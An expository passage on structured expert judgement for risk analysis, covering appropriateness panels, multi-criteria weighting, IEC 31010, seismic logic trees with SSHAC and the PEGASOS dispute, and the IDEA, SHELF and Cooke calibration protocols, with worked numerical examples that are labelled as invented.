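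A panel rating risk analysis methods needs a definite alternative to compare each method with, such as the same engineers discussing the case without a diagram. A Spanish heart panel, for example, rated surgery against continued drug treatment, so everyone knew what the patient would get otherwise. The medical panels also ignore cost, which makes less sense for methods that may differ mainly in how much staff time they take. The organisers could fix the time at, say, two days for every method. A harm from using a method might be false confidence that leads an operator to skip a barrier it needed.

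Medical panellists are told to imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital. Panels rating risk analysis methods should keep this convention and rate event trees, for example, as an ordinary team would draw them. The scale should also have a separate "cannot judge" box, because a 5, the midpoint, can mean either that benefits and harms balance or that the rater can't tell. Many engineers' 5s would mean the latter, since few engineers have used more than a handful of methods.

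Rating the 42 techniques in the IEC standard for four purposes at three levels of data would give a panel 504 items, which is a manageable number. Medical lists have ranged from about 200 items to more than 3,000, and researchers generally find them difficult to manage only above 2,000. Preparing the evidence is harder. Fitch and colleagues estimate that a literature review takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists.

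### A hypothetical panel

Suppose nine panellists rate event trees for two purposes, both concerning AI-written phishing against a grid operator. The ratings are invented.

| Purpose | Ratings | Median | Mean | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing safeguards | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 7.6 | Suitable |
| Finding unforeseen hazards | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 5 | 4.8 | Uncertain, with disagreement |

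The first result is straightforward. In the second, four people think event trees are bad at finding unforeseen hazards, four think they are good at it, and one is in the middle. A report that gave only the mean of 4.8 would suggest that the panel found event trees mediocre. That would be true if the ratings were two 4s and seven 5s, which have the same mean. The regulator should look for another method if everybody thinks this one is mediocre, but should find out why if the panel is split.

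Both cases have a median of 5 and are classed as "uncertain", so only the individual ratings, or a separate note of disagreement, show the split. The disagreement rule changes the class only when the median is high or low. For example, the ratings 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, which would make the item suitable, but it is classed as uncertain because three people rated it 3 or lower.

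In the meeting, the moderator might ask what kind of hazard people had in mind, and learn that those who gave low ratings were thinking of new starting events, such as an attack through household car chargers, while those who gave high ratings were thinking of new sequences that follow a known start. The panel can then split the item in two, as a heart panel did when its members realised they felt differently about negative and inconclusive stress tests. The new ratings might be 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 for starting events and 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 for sequences. This would resolve the disagreement without anyone giving in, because the panel would rate event trees unsuitable for the first purpose and suitable for the second.

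The results also depend on the thresholds the organisers choose. Khodyakov and colleagues mention, as an example, a rule that defines consensus as at least 75% of ratings being above 7. Only five of the nine ratings (56%) for comparing safeguards are above 7, so the panel would not reach consensus on its clearest result. If the rule were "7 or above", eight of the nine (89%) would count and the panel would reach consensus. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see any ratings.

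The disagreement rule has a similar problem, because it counts a 7 as high but not a 6. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, six of twelve panellists chose 1 to 3 and the other six chose 6 to 8. The standard rule requires at least four people at each end for a panel of that size. Only two of the high ratings reached 7, so officially there was no disagreement. Researchers in Madrid developed an alternative that uses the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, $P_{30}$ and $P_{70}$. A panel disagrees if

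$$P_{70} - P_{30} > 2.35 + 1.5 \left| 5 - \frac{P_{30} + P_{70}}{2} \right|.$$

The last term raises the threshold when most ratings are near one end of the scale, where a few outliers matter less. For event trees and unforeseen hazards, the percentiles calculated in a spreadsheet are 2.4 and 7.0. The distance between them is 4.6, which exceeds the threshold of 2.8, so the panel disagrees under this rule too. The twelve-person example also counts as a split under the formula, but only narrowly, since the distance is 3.7 and the threshold is 3.63.

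A regulator that wants to make event trees compulsory also needs to ask whether they are necessary as well as appropriate. Medical panels sometimes hold a third round on this question, in which an appropriate procedure is also necessary if it would be improper not to offer it. An event tree can be a good way to compare safeguards even if leaving it out would not be negligent.

### Who is on the panel

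Researchers have studied how far the ratings of medical panels depend on who the raters are. Coulter, Adams and Shekelle compared two panels of nine that RAND convened in 1990 and 1991 to rate spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel included both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other included only chiropractors. Fitch and colleagues cite this comparison as part of the evidence that panels from a single discipline generally rate more indications as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the people who perform a procedure give it the highest average ratings, doctors in related specialties come next, and primary care doctors give the lowest.

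Nine event-tree consultants would probably rate event trees favorably for the same reasons. Their ratings could still be right, since the people who use a method most may also know best what it can do. But a regulator's choice of panel partly determines the result, so the regulator should at least include people who use rival methods and people who have to act on the results, and publish the ratings by group.

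Even panels of similar people can disagree. In one study, researchers randomly divided nominated experts into three parallel panels on heart surgery and angioplasty, and three on hysterectomy. The heart panels agreed well, but the hysterectomy panels, which had much less research to draw on, agreed less than adequately. Fitch and colleagues conjecture that the method is most reliable when panellists extrapolate from solid evidence. Methods for analysing catastrophes are probably closer to the hysterectomy case, so a regulator would do well to give the same list to two separate panels before relying on either.

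The strongest evidence that panels can be right comes from an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. When a panel rated it in 1984, there had been only one randomised trial. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons were performing, and contradicted none of its ratings. However, surgeons see what happens to many of their patients, while few people who analyse national blackouts ever see one. Panellists who share the same training may also share the same mistakes, so agreement among nine of them can be much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent panellists.

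### Criteria and weights

A rating from 1 to 9 rolls everything a panellist cares about into one number. An engineer who gives a Bayesian network a 4 may think it inaccurate, or accurate but too difficult for most teams. Multi-criteria scoring separates these judgements. The panel chooses criteria, scores every method on each one, and gives each criterion a weight. The total for a method is the weighted sum

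$$V = \sum_{k} w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1,$$

where $s_k$ is its score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

A panel could start from the five criteria in *Approach for Application-Specific Selection of Risk Assessment Methods* (2021), in which Nikelowski and Voss advise small and medium-sized companies on supply chain risks. The criteria are ease of use, the need for special software, the source of the data, the effort required, and the accuracy of the output. Nikelowski and Voss consider checklists easy to use and quantitative methods hard, because quantitative methods require mathematical, statistical or simulation skills.

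Suppose a panel uses three of these criteria to choose between a Bayesian network and an event tree for comparing safeguards. The panel agrees on the following scores, which are invented for this example and range from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Method | Accuracy | Ease of use | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Event tree | 6 | 8 | 7 |

A national regulator worried about blackouts might give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the other two criteria 0.1 each. The Bayesian network then scores 7.8 and the event tree 6.3. A small grid operator with two analysts might choose weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which give the event tree 6.9 and the Bayesian network 5.4. The regulator and the operator agree on every fact about the two methods and differ only on how much staff time and difficulty greater accuracy justifies, which expertise in event trees doesn't settle.

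If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when the weight on accuracy passes 0.6. This threshold is more useful than either total because readers can compare their own weight on accuracy with it. Averaging different people's weights can mislead. The average of the regulator's and the operator's weights is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, at which the methods tie at 6.6, although neither the regulator nor the operator rates them equally.

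Adding up scores also lets a useless method rank well because it is convenient. Tossing a coin to choose between the safeguards would score 0 for accuracy and 10 for both ease and low effort. With the small operator's weights, its total is 6.0, which is higher than the Bayesian network's. The panel should therefore set a minimum accuracy first and score only the methods that meet it. It should also define the ends of each scale before anyone chooses weights, because a weight of 0.3 on effort means something very different on a scale from two days to four days than on a scale from two days to two years.

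An elicitation can keep facts and values apart by asking separate questions about each. Yeganegi, Komendantova and Danielson (2025) do this for disaster measures in *Measuring the experts' perception on the suitability of natural disaster risk mitigation*. They show experts the estimated impacts of possible disasters and ask them to rank the criteria by importance, using gaps in the ranking to show larger differences. The analysts turn the rankings into weights and calculate which measures rank highest, so the experts judge what matters locally without rating the measures themselves. A regulator choosing among methods could likewise ask specialists to score the methods and grid operators to weight the criteria.

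### The tables in IEC 31010

The best-known general assessment of risk analysis methods comes from the committee that wrote the standard IEC 31010. The standard describes techniques and categorises them in an annex of tables. One table lists indicative characteristics of each technique, and another shows how applicable each technique is to the steps of the risk management process in ISO 31000, a more general standard.

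A step in a process is broader than a purpose, so a grid operator who knows that a technique applies to risk analysis still doesn't know whether it beats the alternatives for comparing two particular safeguards in two days with no incident data. The standard groups its descriptions of the techniques in a similar way, with event trees under consequences and likelihood, and scenario analysis under identifying risk. A separate group for analysing controls includes bow tie analysis, which sets out the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other. An operator who looked only in that group would miss event trees, although comparing safeguards often requires estimates of likelihood.

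The dependability committee behind the standard has members from every national committee that wants to take part. In international standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues, and it doesn't require unanimity. National bodies then vote on the final draft as a whole, so the approval of 44 of the 46 ISO members that voted doesn't show that they endorsed the ratings of a particular method, such as event trees. A member who doubted one table entry could easily have voted yes, and a member who had never used Bayesian networks would have had little reason to object to their ratings. In a RAND/UCLA panel, by contrast, every panellist rates every item, and three dissenters out of nine can be enough to change the result.

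Later approvals add authority but little evidence. The European electrotechnical standards body approved the text unchanged in July 2019, which obliged its members in 34 countries to adopt it as a national standard. Malaysia adopted an identical version in 2021.

The Italian standards body UNI (2019) says that the standard summarises each technique, compares possible applications, benefits and limitations, and refers readers to more detailed sources. This gives an operator reasons to dispute, which a bare rating would not. But the standard's table of contents lists no section on tests comparing the techniques, or on how far committee members disagreed. The annex is also "informative", which in a standard means it contains no requirements. Its tables are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist for a panel to rate.

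Other guides borrow from the standard, and this can make its judgements look better supported than they are. Nikelowski and Voss derived their five criteria from an earlier edition of the standard and a survey of companies, and they cite that edition repeatedly when they grade methods for ease of use. Any agreement between their grades and the standard's is therefore partly a result of borrowing.

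## How do experts assign weights to competing risk models?

A panel that rates methods usually helps somebody pick one, but earthquake analysts often keep several rival models and give each a weight, because the records are too short to show which model is best and the choice can change the answer considerably. Each weight is a judgement about a model that directly affects the final estimate, so misjudging a model's quality introduces an error into that estimate.

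### The arithmetic of a logic tree

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It needs a model of where and how often earthquakes start, and a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Analysts arrange the alternatives in a logic tree, a set of alternative models or assumptions, each with a weight, whose results they combine. If model $m$ has weight $w_m$ and gives an annual rate $\lambda_m$, the combined rate is

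$$\lambda = \sum_m w_m \lambda_m, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

Suppose three ground-motion models put the annual rate of damaging shaking at a nuclear plant at 0.001, 0.0003 and 0.0001. One group of experts chooses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.0003 + 0.2 \times 0.0001 = 0.00061,$$

or about once in 1,600 years. A second group prefers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.00034, or about once in 2,900 years. The model with the highest rate supplies 82% of the first total. It still supplies 59% of the second, although the second group gave it only a fifth of the weight.

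A full tree has a fork for every uncertain choice, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. For example, a path through a source model weighted 0.6 and a ground-motion model weighted 0.5 has a weight of 0.3. A tree with five forks of three branches each has 243 paths.

### The SSHAC process

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States relied on experts and reached significantly different results. Two government bodies and an industry research institute later sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee looked at several earlier studies and concluded that their results often differed because of procedure rather than technical matters, according to *A novel multiple-expert protocol to manage uncertainty and subjective choices*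 (Selva, Argyroudis and colleagues, 2024). It published its guidelines in 1997, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated them in 2018 in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

A SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

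The guidelines separate arguing for a model from judging it. A proponent advocates a particular model, often her own, and defends it against questions. An evaluator impartially examines all the relevant data and models, including any of her own. An integrator decides which models go into the logic tree and sets their weights. The same people normally evaluate and integrate, and one of them may temporarily act as a proponent if everyone present knows about the switch. According to the NRC, people who switched roles this way have been willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and some proposed that the team not adopt them.

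| Level | Who builds the logic tree | Outside experts | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | None required; the team reviews the literature | At least two |
| 2 | A small team, or several | The team contacts people who know the data or advocate a model | Two or more, who also comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | A team of five or more | They attend two workshops; a third covers the preliminary model | Ideally five |
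| 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own tree, which a facilitator combines | As at Level 3 | As at Level 3 |

All four levels have the same aim. Cost and effort rise most between Levels 2 and 3, and the NRC generally considers Levels 3 and 4 equivalent in the confidence they give a regulator.

The integrators must write down a technical reason for each weight and for each model they leave out. The NRC tells them to drop a model they consider indefensible rather than include it with a low weight. If the first group in the example above added a fourth model with a rate of 0.01 and a token weight of 0.05, and shrank the other weights to make room, the total would rise from 0.00061 to 0.00108, and nearly half of it would come from a model that nobody believes. The NRC also warns of the opposite error, a range that is too narrow, because people tend to underestimate their uncertainty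 and the published models may not cover all the possibilities.

Experts may also be tempted to choose weights that produce a convenient answer. If engineers designed a plant for a rate of 0.0005, a group that sees a total of 0.00061 has a reason to reconsider its weights. The NRC therefore suggests expressing the shaking in early results relative to a base case, so that experts can see which choices matter without seeing how strong the calculated shaking is.

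Peer reviewers follow the study from the start. They judge whether the team has justified its weights, not whether they would have chosen the same ones. The NRC says no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range, so confirmation has to come from the process and the reviewers' endorsement. Such confirmation is good evidence that the team considered the rival models and gave its reasons, but weaker evidence that the weights are right.

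### What does a weight mean?

A weight of 0.5 might be the probability that a model is true or a rating of the model's merit. Seismologists have argued about this since 2005, according to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the documentation for a program that calculates earthquake risk. If the second group's weights are probabilities, there is an 80% chance that the true rate is 0.0003 or lower. That conclusion has no basis if the weights are ratings of merit, like a panel's scores from 1 to 9, and the combined rate is then just a compromise between the models.

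Weights can be probabilities only if the branches are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them holds. OpenQuake reports general agreement on this requirement, but Bommer and Scherbaum think it questionable whether logic trees meet it in practice. For instance, two models fitted to many of the same recordings are hardly mutually exclusive. With equal weights, the three models above give a total of 0.00047. Adding a near copy of the first model and weighting all four equally raises the total to 0.0006, even though there is no new evidence about earthquakes. The branches are also not exhaustive if every model in the tree is badly wrong.

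In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson agrees that models are never true, but argues that some are better than others. He takes a model's weight to be the probability that it is better than the others considered. Exactly one model must be the best, so the weights can obey the rules of probability. This reading is coherent, but experts need to agree on what "better" means, because a model can be the best for small earthquakes nearby and the worst for large ones far away. The best of three models may also be far from the truth, so treating its rate as the true rate is a further assumption.

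Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, says that the branches and weights together must represent an underlying continuous distribution. On this view, a single weight means little by itself, and the team should check whether the whole tree gives a sensible centre and spread.

An organiser should at least tell the experts which question they are answering. One expert might give a model a weight of 0.5 because its documentation is excellent, while another might do so because they think it has a 50% chance of predicting best. Averaging their weights combines answers to two different questions.

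### Revising the weights with data

If the weights are probabilities, new observations can revise them through Bayes' rule:

$$w_m' = \frac{w_m L_m}{\sum_j w_j L_j}.$$

The likelihood $L_m$ is the probability of the observed data according to model $m$. Suppose the first group starts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and new recordings have likelihoods of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The products are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.06, which add up to 0.20. Dividing by that total gives new weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

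The model that the experts weighted most heavily loses half its weight because the data were three times as likely under either of the other two models. The combined rate falls from 0.00061 to about 0.00042. The other two models predicted the data equally well, so their weights keep the 3 to 2 ratio the experts chose.

As with national blackouts, years without damaging shaking provide little evidence. Fifty such years would move the original weights only to 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. Recordings of weaker shaking are more useful because the same models also predict it.

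The rule has limits even when data are plentiful. A model that the experts left out has a weight of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. The data must also be new, since a model will fit the recordings its developers used to build it. Treating related recordings as independent can also greatly overstate the evidence for one model over another. If one model makes each recording 1.2 times as likely as another does, 100 independent recordings favour it by a factor of about 80 million, but 100 recordings of the same earthquake provide much less evidence than that.

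### Expert weights and recorded earthquakes

The European project SHARE considered expert weights alongside a test on data. Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, started with more than 250 published ground-motion models. They kept 35 and excluded the rest for reasons including poor documentation, irrelevant geological settings and replacement by newer work.

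Six experts then weighted the candidates for the different geological settings in Europe. Separately, analysts scored the models on recorded earthquakes with the formula

$$\text{score}_m = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 g_m(x_i),$$

where $g_m(x_i)$ is the probability density that model $m$ assigns to recording $x_i$, and a lower score is better. Because the score is an average, it doesn't become more extreme merely because there are more recordings, as the Bayesian weights do. The analysts then estimated how far the data supported or counted against each model, compared with giving every model the same weight.

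The project group used both sets of results to choose the smallest set of models that would cover the uncertainty. It chose four for regions with active, shallow faults and four for subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. In most cases the group also agreed on the weights. Where it did not, it calculated hazard maps with the rival sets of weights and found that the weights influenced the hazard less than the selection of models did.

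In the three-model example, the choice of models can also affect the rate more than the choice of weights. Switching from the first group's weights to the second's cuts the rate by a factor of 1.8, but dropping the first model and rescaling the other two weights cuts it by a factor of 2.8. Experts may therefore do better to spend their time on which models to include than on whether to give a model a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

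SHARE's final weights drew on both expert judgement and data testing, so their fit to the data is weak evidence about the experts' judgement alone. One of the six experts also worked on the data testing and another helped to pre-select the models, although Delavaud and colleagues describe the two approaches as independent. At least three of the six had co-written a candidate model, which made them potential proponents as well as evaluators.

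The recordings were also more relevant to some uses than to others. In many active parts of Europe, the hazard that matters for most buildings comes mainly from nearby earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5.5, which are common enough to test a model. Rarer shaking can depend on larger earthquakes. For sites within the most active zones of southern Italy, nearby earthquakes above magnitude 6.5 dominate the hazard from slow shaking only at return periods of about 5,000 years. Testing a model on moderate earthquakes gives less evidence of how well it predicts shaking from these larger ones.

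For the old, stable rock around the Baltic, the group selected only two models, both from eastern North America. Two similar models produce a narrow spread of results, so a tree can show the least uncertainty in the regions experts know least about. The 2020 European hazard model instead used a single "backbone" model, which analysts adjust up and down to cover the uncertainty.

### The dispute over PEGASOS

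From 2000 to 2004, Swiss nuclear utilities sponsored PEGASOS, a SSHAC Level 4 study of the country's four nuclear plant sites. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, argued that the method could greatly overestimate the hazard in areas with little seismic activity because it lets uncertainties accumulate without constraint. He reported that the preliminary PEGASOS results had failed every benchmark test in his review.

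Uncertainties can accumulate in a tree even when every fork is evenly balanced. Suppose the middle estimate of a rate is 0.0001, and the tree has three forks. At each fork, the experts give equal weight to a branch that triples the rate and a branch that divides it by three. On average, each fork multiplies the rate by $(3 + 1/3)/2 \approx 1.67$, so three forks multiply it by about 4.6, giving a combined rate of 0.00046. The one path out of eight that triples the rate three times supplies 73% of the combined rate.

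The average of 0.00046 is correct if the experts really can't tell whether each factor is three times too low or too high, and the factors are independent. It is too high if the experts widened each range as a precaution, or if the three pessimistic assumptions could not all hold at once. The example can't show which of these describes PEGASOS.

Ten seismologists and engineers replied to Klügel in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They said that he had misconceived the role of uncertainty and that his validation exercises did not validate anything. In their view, the exercises were just separate hazard calculations based on varying and often questionable assumptions, so it meant little that the answers differed. If that description is fair, the benchmarks could show that the calculations disagreed but not which one was too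 high. Determining that would have required physical evidence, such as recordings or damage from past earthquakes. However, the reply doesn't show that the PEGASOS figures were right.

Bommer and Abrahamson attribute the higher hazard estimates in modern studies mainly to older studies having ignored the variability of ground motion or treated it in a way that reduced its effect, so higher figures alone would not have settled the dispute. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Klügel's later work lists his affiliation as the Gösgen nuclear plant, and Julian Bommer and Kevin Coppersmith, who helped write the reply, later co-wrote the NRC's 2018 guidelines.

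After PEGASOS, the utilities commissioned a refinement to reduce the uncertainties by collecting more data and using advances in ground-motion modelling, according to Renault (2014) in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*, described checking the plausibility of the results against known historical events and recommended comparing probabilistic results with physical models of particular earthquakes.

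### Several hazards at once

A seismologist can choose from hundreds of ground-motion models, but an analyst studying a port that faces both earthquakes and tsunamis may have no model for some steps, such as how a wave damages a quay that an earthquake has already cracked. Selva and colleagues designed their protocol partly for such cases, where there are no alternative models to compare. Experts also have to decide which hazards to include and how one might trigger or worsen another.

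The protocol has five roles. A project manager sets the questions and the budget, and a technical integrator leads the science. An implementation team does the calculations. A pool of experts, typically 7 to 15 people, advises on the critical choices, and a review panel follows the project throughout. The pool answers written questionnaires anonymously, and the integrator combines the answers mathematically, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did better on test questions. Managers and reviewers can't join the pool, but members of the implementation team can. Selva and colleagues suggest that more than half the pool should come from outside the project. The integrator acts as a moderator, whereas in a SSHAC study she would judge the models herself.

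The work has three phases. In the first, the organisers choose the participants, the pool ranks the hazards, sources and interactions that deserve attention, and the team lists the available models. The integrator then drafts a plan, which the panel reviews. The second phase is the assessment, with another round of advice and review. The third is for finalising and communicating the results. If the pool disagrees strongly at any stage, the integrator can call a meeting, run more calculations or bring in other experts.

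The ranking techniques Selva and colleagues mention include the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare alternatives two at a time. Suppose an expert considers model A twice as good as B, and B twice as good as C. If she is consistent, she will also consider A four times as good as C, and the scores will be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If she instead prefers C to A, the organisers know to ask her why. Such scores can help decide which models to build first. Because they add up to one, they could easily be used as weights in a logic tree, but a model judged twice as good isn't necessarily twice as likely to be right.

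The protocol is a compromise between two traditions. SSHAC relies on long discussions in which experts learn from one another, while many elicitation specialists want experts to answer alone so that strong personalities can't sway the group. Selva and colleagues applied the protocol to a multi-hazard analysis of a port and to a regional assessment of tsunami hazard, which shows that the same steps can work for very different projects. Researchers could test whether the protocol produces better weights by having a SSHAC team and a team using the protocol assess the same hazard, then scoring both sets of weights against later recordings.

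### When no observations can revise the weights

Without data, Bayes' rule leaves the initial weights unchanged. Earthquake analysts can usually avoid this problem because small earthquakes are common and rival models all predict ground shaking, which can be measured. Models of a catastrophe that has never happened may have no measurable prediction in common, and this difficulty also affects proposals to combine several AI risk models. Experts can still separate the roles of proponent and evaluator, record their reasons and drop models they can't defend, but reviewers can check only the reasoning. Musson argues that even earthquake analysts have no way to express some uncertainties.

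The weights also matter more when the models disagree more. Suppose one model puts the annual rate of a catastrophe at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.00001. If the experts give the first model a weight of 0.1, the combined rate is about 0.001, and if they give it 0.01, the rate is about 0.0001. The combined rate is roughly 0.01 times the first model's weight, so the second model hardly matters. If a regulator's limit is 0.0005 a year, the risk exceeds it when the first model gets more than about 5% of the weight, and the experts have no observation that could tell them whether it should.

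## Can an expert's judgement be scored before it is relied on?

Even when an expert's weight or probability cannot be checked against observation, the organiser can still test the expert. She asks each expert seed questions, whose answers she knows or will soon know, and scores the replies before relying on the expert's other judgements. Almost all experience with such scores concerns quantities, such as infection rates or the failure of gas pipes. It is harder to establish whether the scores also indicate how reliable an expert's opinions on methods are.

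### Three protocols for judging quantities

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) as a modified Delphi with two rounds. AI risk modellers have since adopted it. Experts first answer privately. They then see one another's answers under code names, discuss them with a facilitator, and answer privately again. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. The guide recommends 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and peer recommendations predict accuracy poorly.

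The protocol asks for a quantity in four steps. Suppose the question is how many of a grid operator's 1,000 staff would click on an AI-written phishing email. The expert gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and her confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The analyst then rescales every interval to the same level of confidence. If $L$, $B$ and $U$ are the lowest, best and highest values, $C$ is the expert's confidence and $S$ is the common level, the new limits are

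$$L' = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 20, a high estimate of 100 and a best estimate of 50, and is 60% confident that the true value lies between the low and high estimates. Rescaling that range to 80% confidence widens it to between 10 and about 117. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people for a confidence level and then replacing it with a standard one made them less overconfident.

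In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one put it at 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. This is a single example from the protocol's own developers, but *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) also reports a test in which pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones.

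The Sheffield framework, SHELF, ends with one probability distribution that the whole group accepts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop he ran in 2014 on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. Five experts read a dossier of evidence, and each privately wrote down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles. All the numbers came from the experts, because a number from the organiser can bias their answers. In one of O'Hagan's classroom experiments, people who were first asked how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims gave higher probabilities, on that question and the next, than people who were first asked about 2 million.

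The facilitator then revealed the five distributions and asked the experts to explain their differences. In SHELF, the group ends by agreeing on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which is easier than getting five people to believe the same thing. The result depends a lot on the facilitator. O'Hagan says the facilitator needs expertise in elicitation, but according to SHELF's website, an untrained person should be able to do a competent job by following the documents carefully. SHELF scores neither the facilitator nor the experts, and nobody will know until 2035 how good the 2014 distribution was.

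### Cooke's calibration score

In the Classical Model, the mathematician Roger Cooke made scoring the centre of the procedure. Experts answer alone, and each gives three values for every quantity: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities

$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

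She does this for the quantities of interest and for the seed questions, typically about ten of them. The analyst counts how often the true answers to the seed questions fell in each interval and divides by the number of questions $N$ to get the shares $s_1$ to $s_4$. As Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, sets out, the distance between the shares and the probabilities is

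$$r = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

where an empty interval adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, $r$ follows approximately a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck:

$$\text{calibration} = P(\chi^2_3 \ge r).$$

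Suppose an outage analyst and a security consultant each answer ten seed questions about power grids.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Analyst | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

For the analyst,

$$r = 20\,(0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln 0.667) \approx 6.22,$$

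which gives a score of about 0.10. For the consultant,

$$r = 20\,(0.8 \ln 8 + 0.2 \ln 0.222) \approx 27.25,$$

and the score is about 0.000005. Both were overconfident, since nine in ten of the answers should have fallen between their outer values and only six and two did. But a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as the analyst one time in ten, and as badly as the consultant about once in 200,000.

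The score also penalises excessive caution, although this is hard to detect with only ten questions. An expert scores 0.55 if all ten answers lie between her 5% and 95% values, five on each side of her median. If the same pattern continues over fifty questions, her score falls to about 0.015, because two or three of the fifty answers should have fallen below her 5% values and as many above her 95% values.

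O'Hagan doubts that people can judge such extreme values at all. He asked people on a course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport, and to give a journey time they were 95% sure of not exceeding and another they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever he asked for first. If experts take 95% to mean only "very likely", Cooke's score partly measures how they read the question. But a user who takes the 95% values literally also needs to know how the experts read it.

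### Information and the combined weight

An expert could achieve good calibration with intervals so wide that they are useless, so Cooke adds a score for information. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, extends it a little at both ends (10% is usual), and measures how far each expert's distribution departs from an even spread over that range. If $d_i$ is the share of the range that interval $i$ takes up, the information in one answer is

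$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{d_i},$$

and the expert's score is the average over the questions. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. The analyst's values are 20, 50 and 80, so her score is 0.23. The consultant answers 40, 50 and 60 and scores 1.15. The true answer doesn't enter into it except in setting the range. Since the range depends on who else is on the panel, Cooke warns against comparing information scores between studies.

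The weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{calibration} \times \text{information} & \text{if calibration} \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the two experts' other answers were like these, the analyst's product would be about 0.023 and the consultant's 0.000006. The analyst would still get nearly 4,000 times the weight, although the consultant was five times as informative. Information therefore affects the weights mainly when experts have similar calibration.

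The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off also lets Cooke show that experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe. The procedure often gives zero weight to experts with good scores, because a few others already provide the same information.

The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. IDEA usually averages their 5% and 95% values instead, which is simpler but can give very poor results. If one expert's interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the average runs from 5 to 6, a range both experts think very unlikely. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this method and call for more research, but keep it for now because participants understand it.

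### The validation record

Most experts do badly on the calibration score. Cooke's data from studies since 2006 cover 530 people, and only 140 of them score above 0.05, a level that 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would reach. The best and worst scores on a panel generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Most panels do include one or two people with acceptable scores, so weighting experts by score can give those people more influence.

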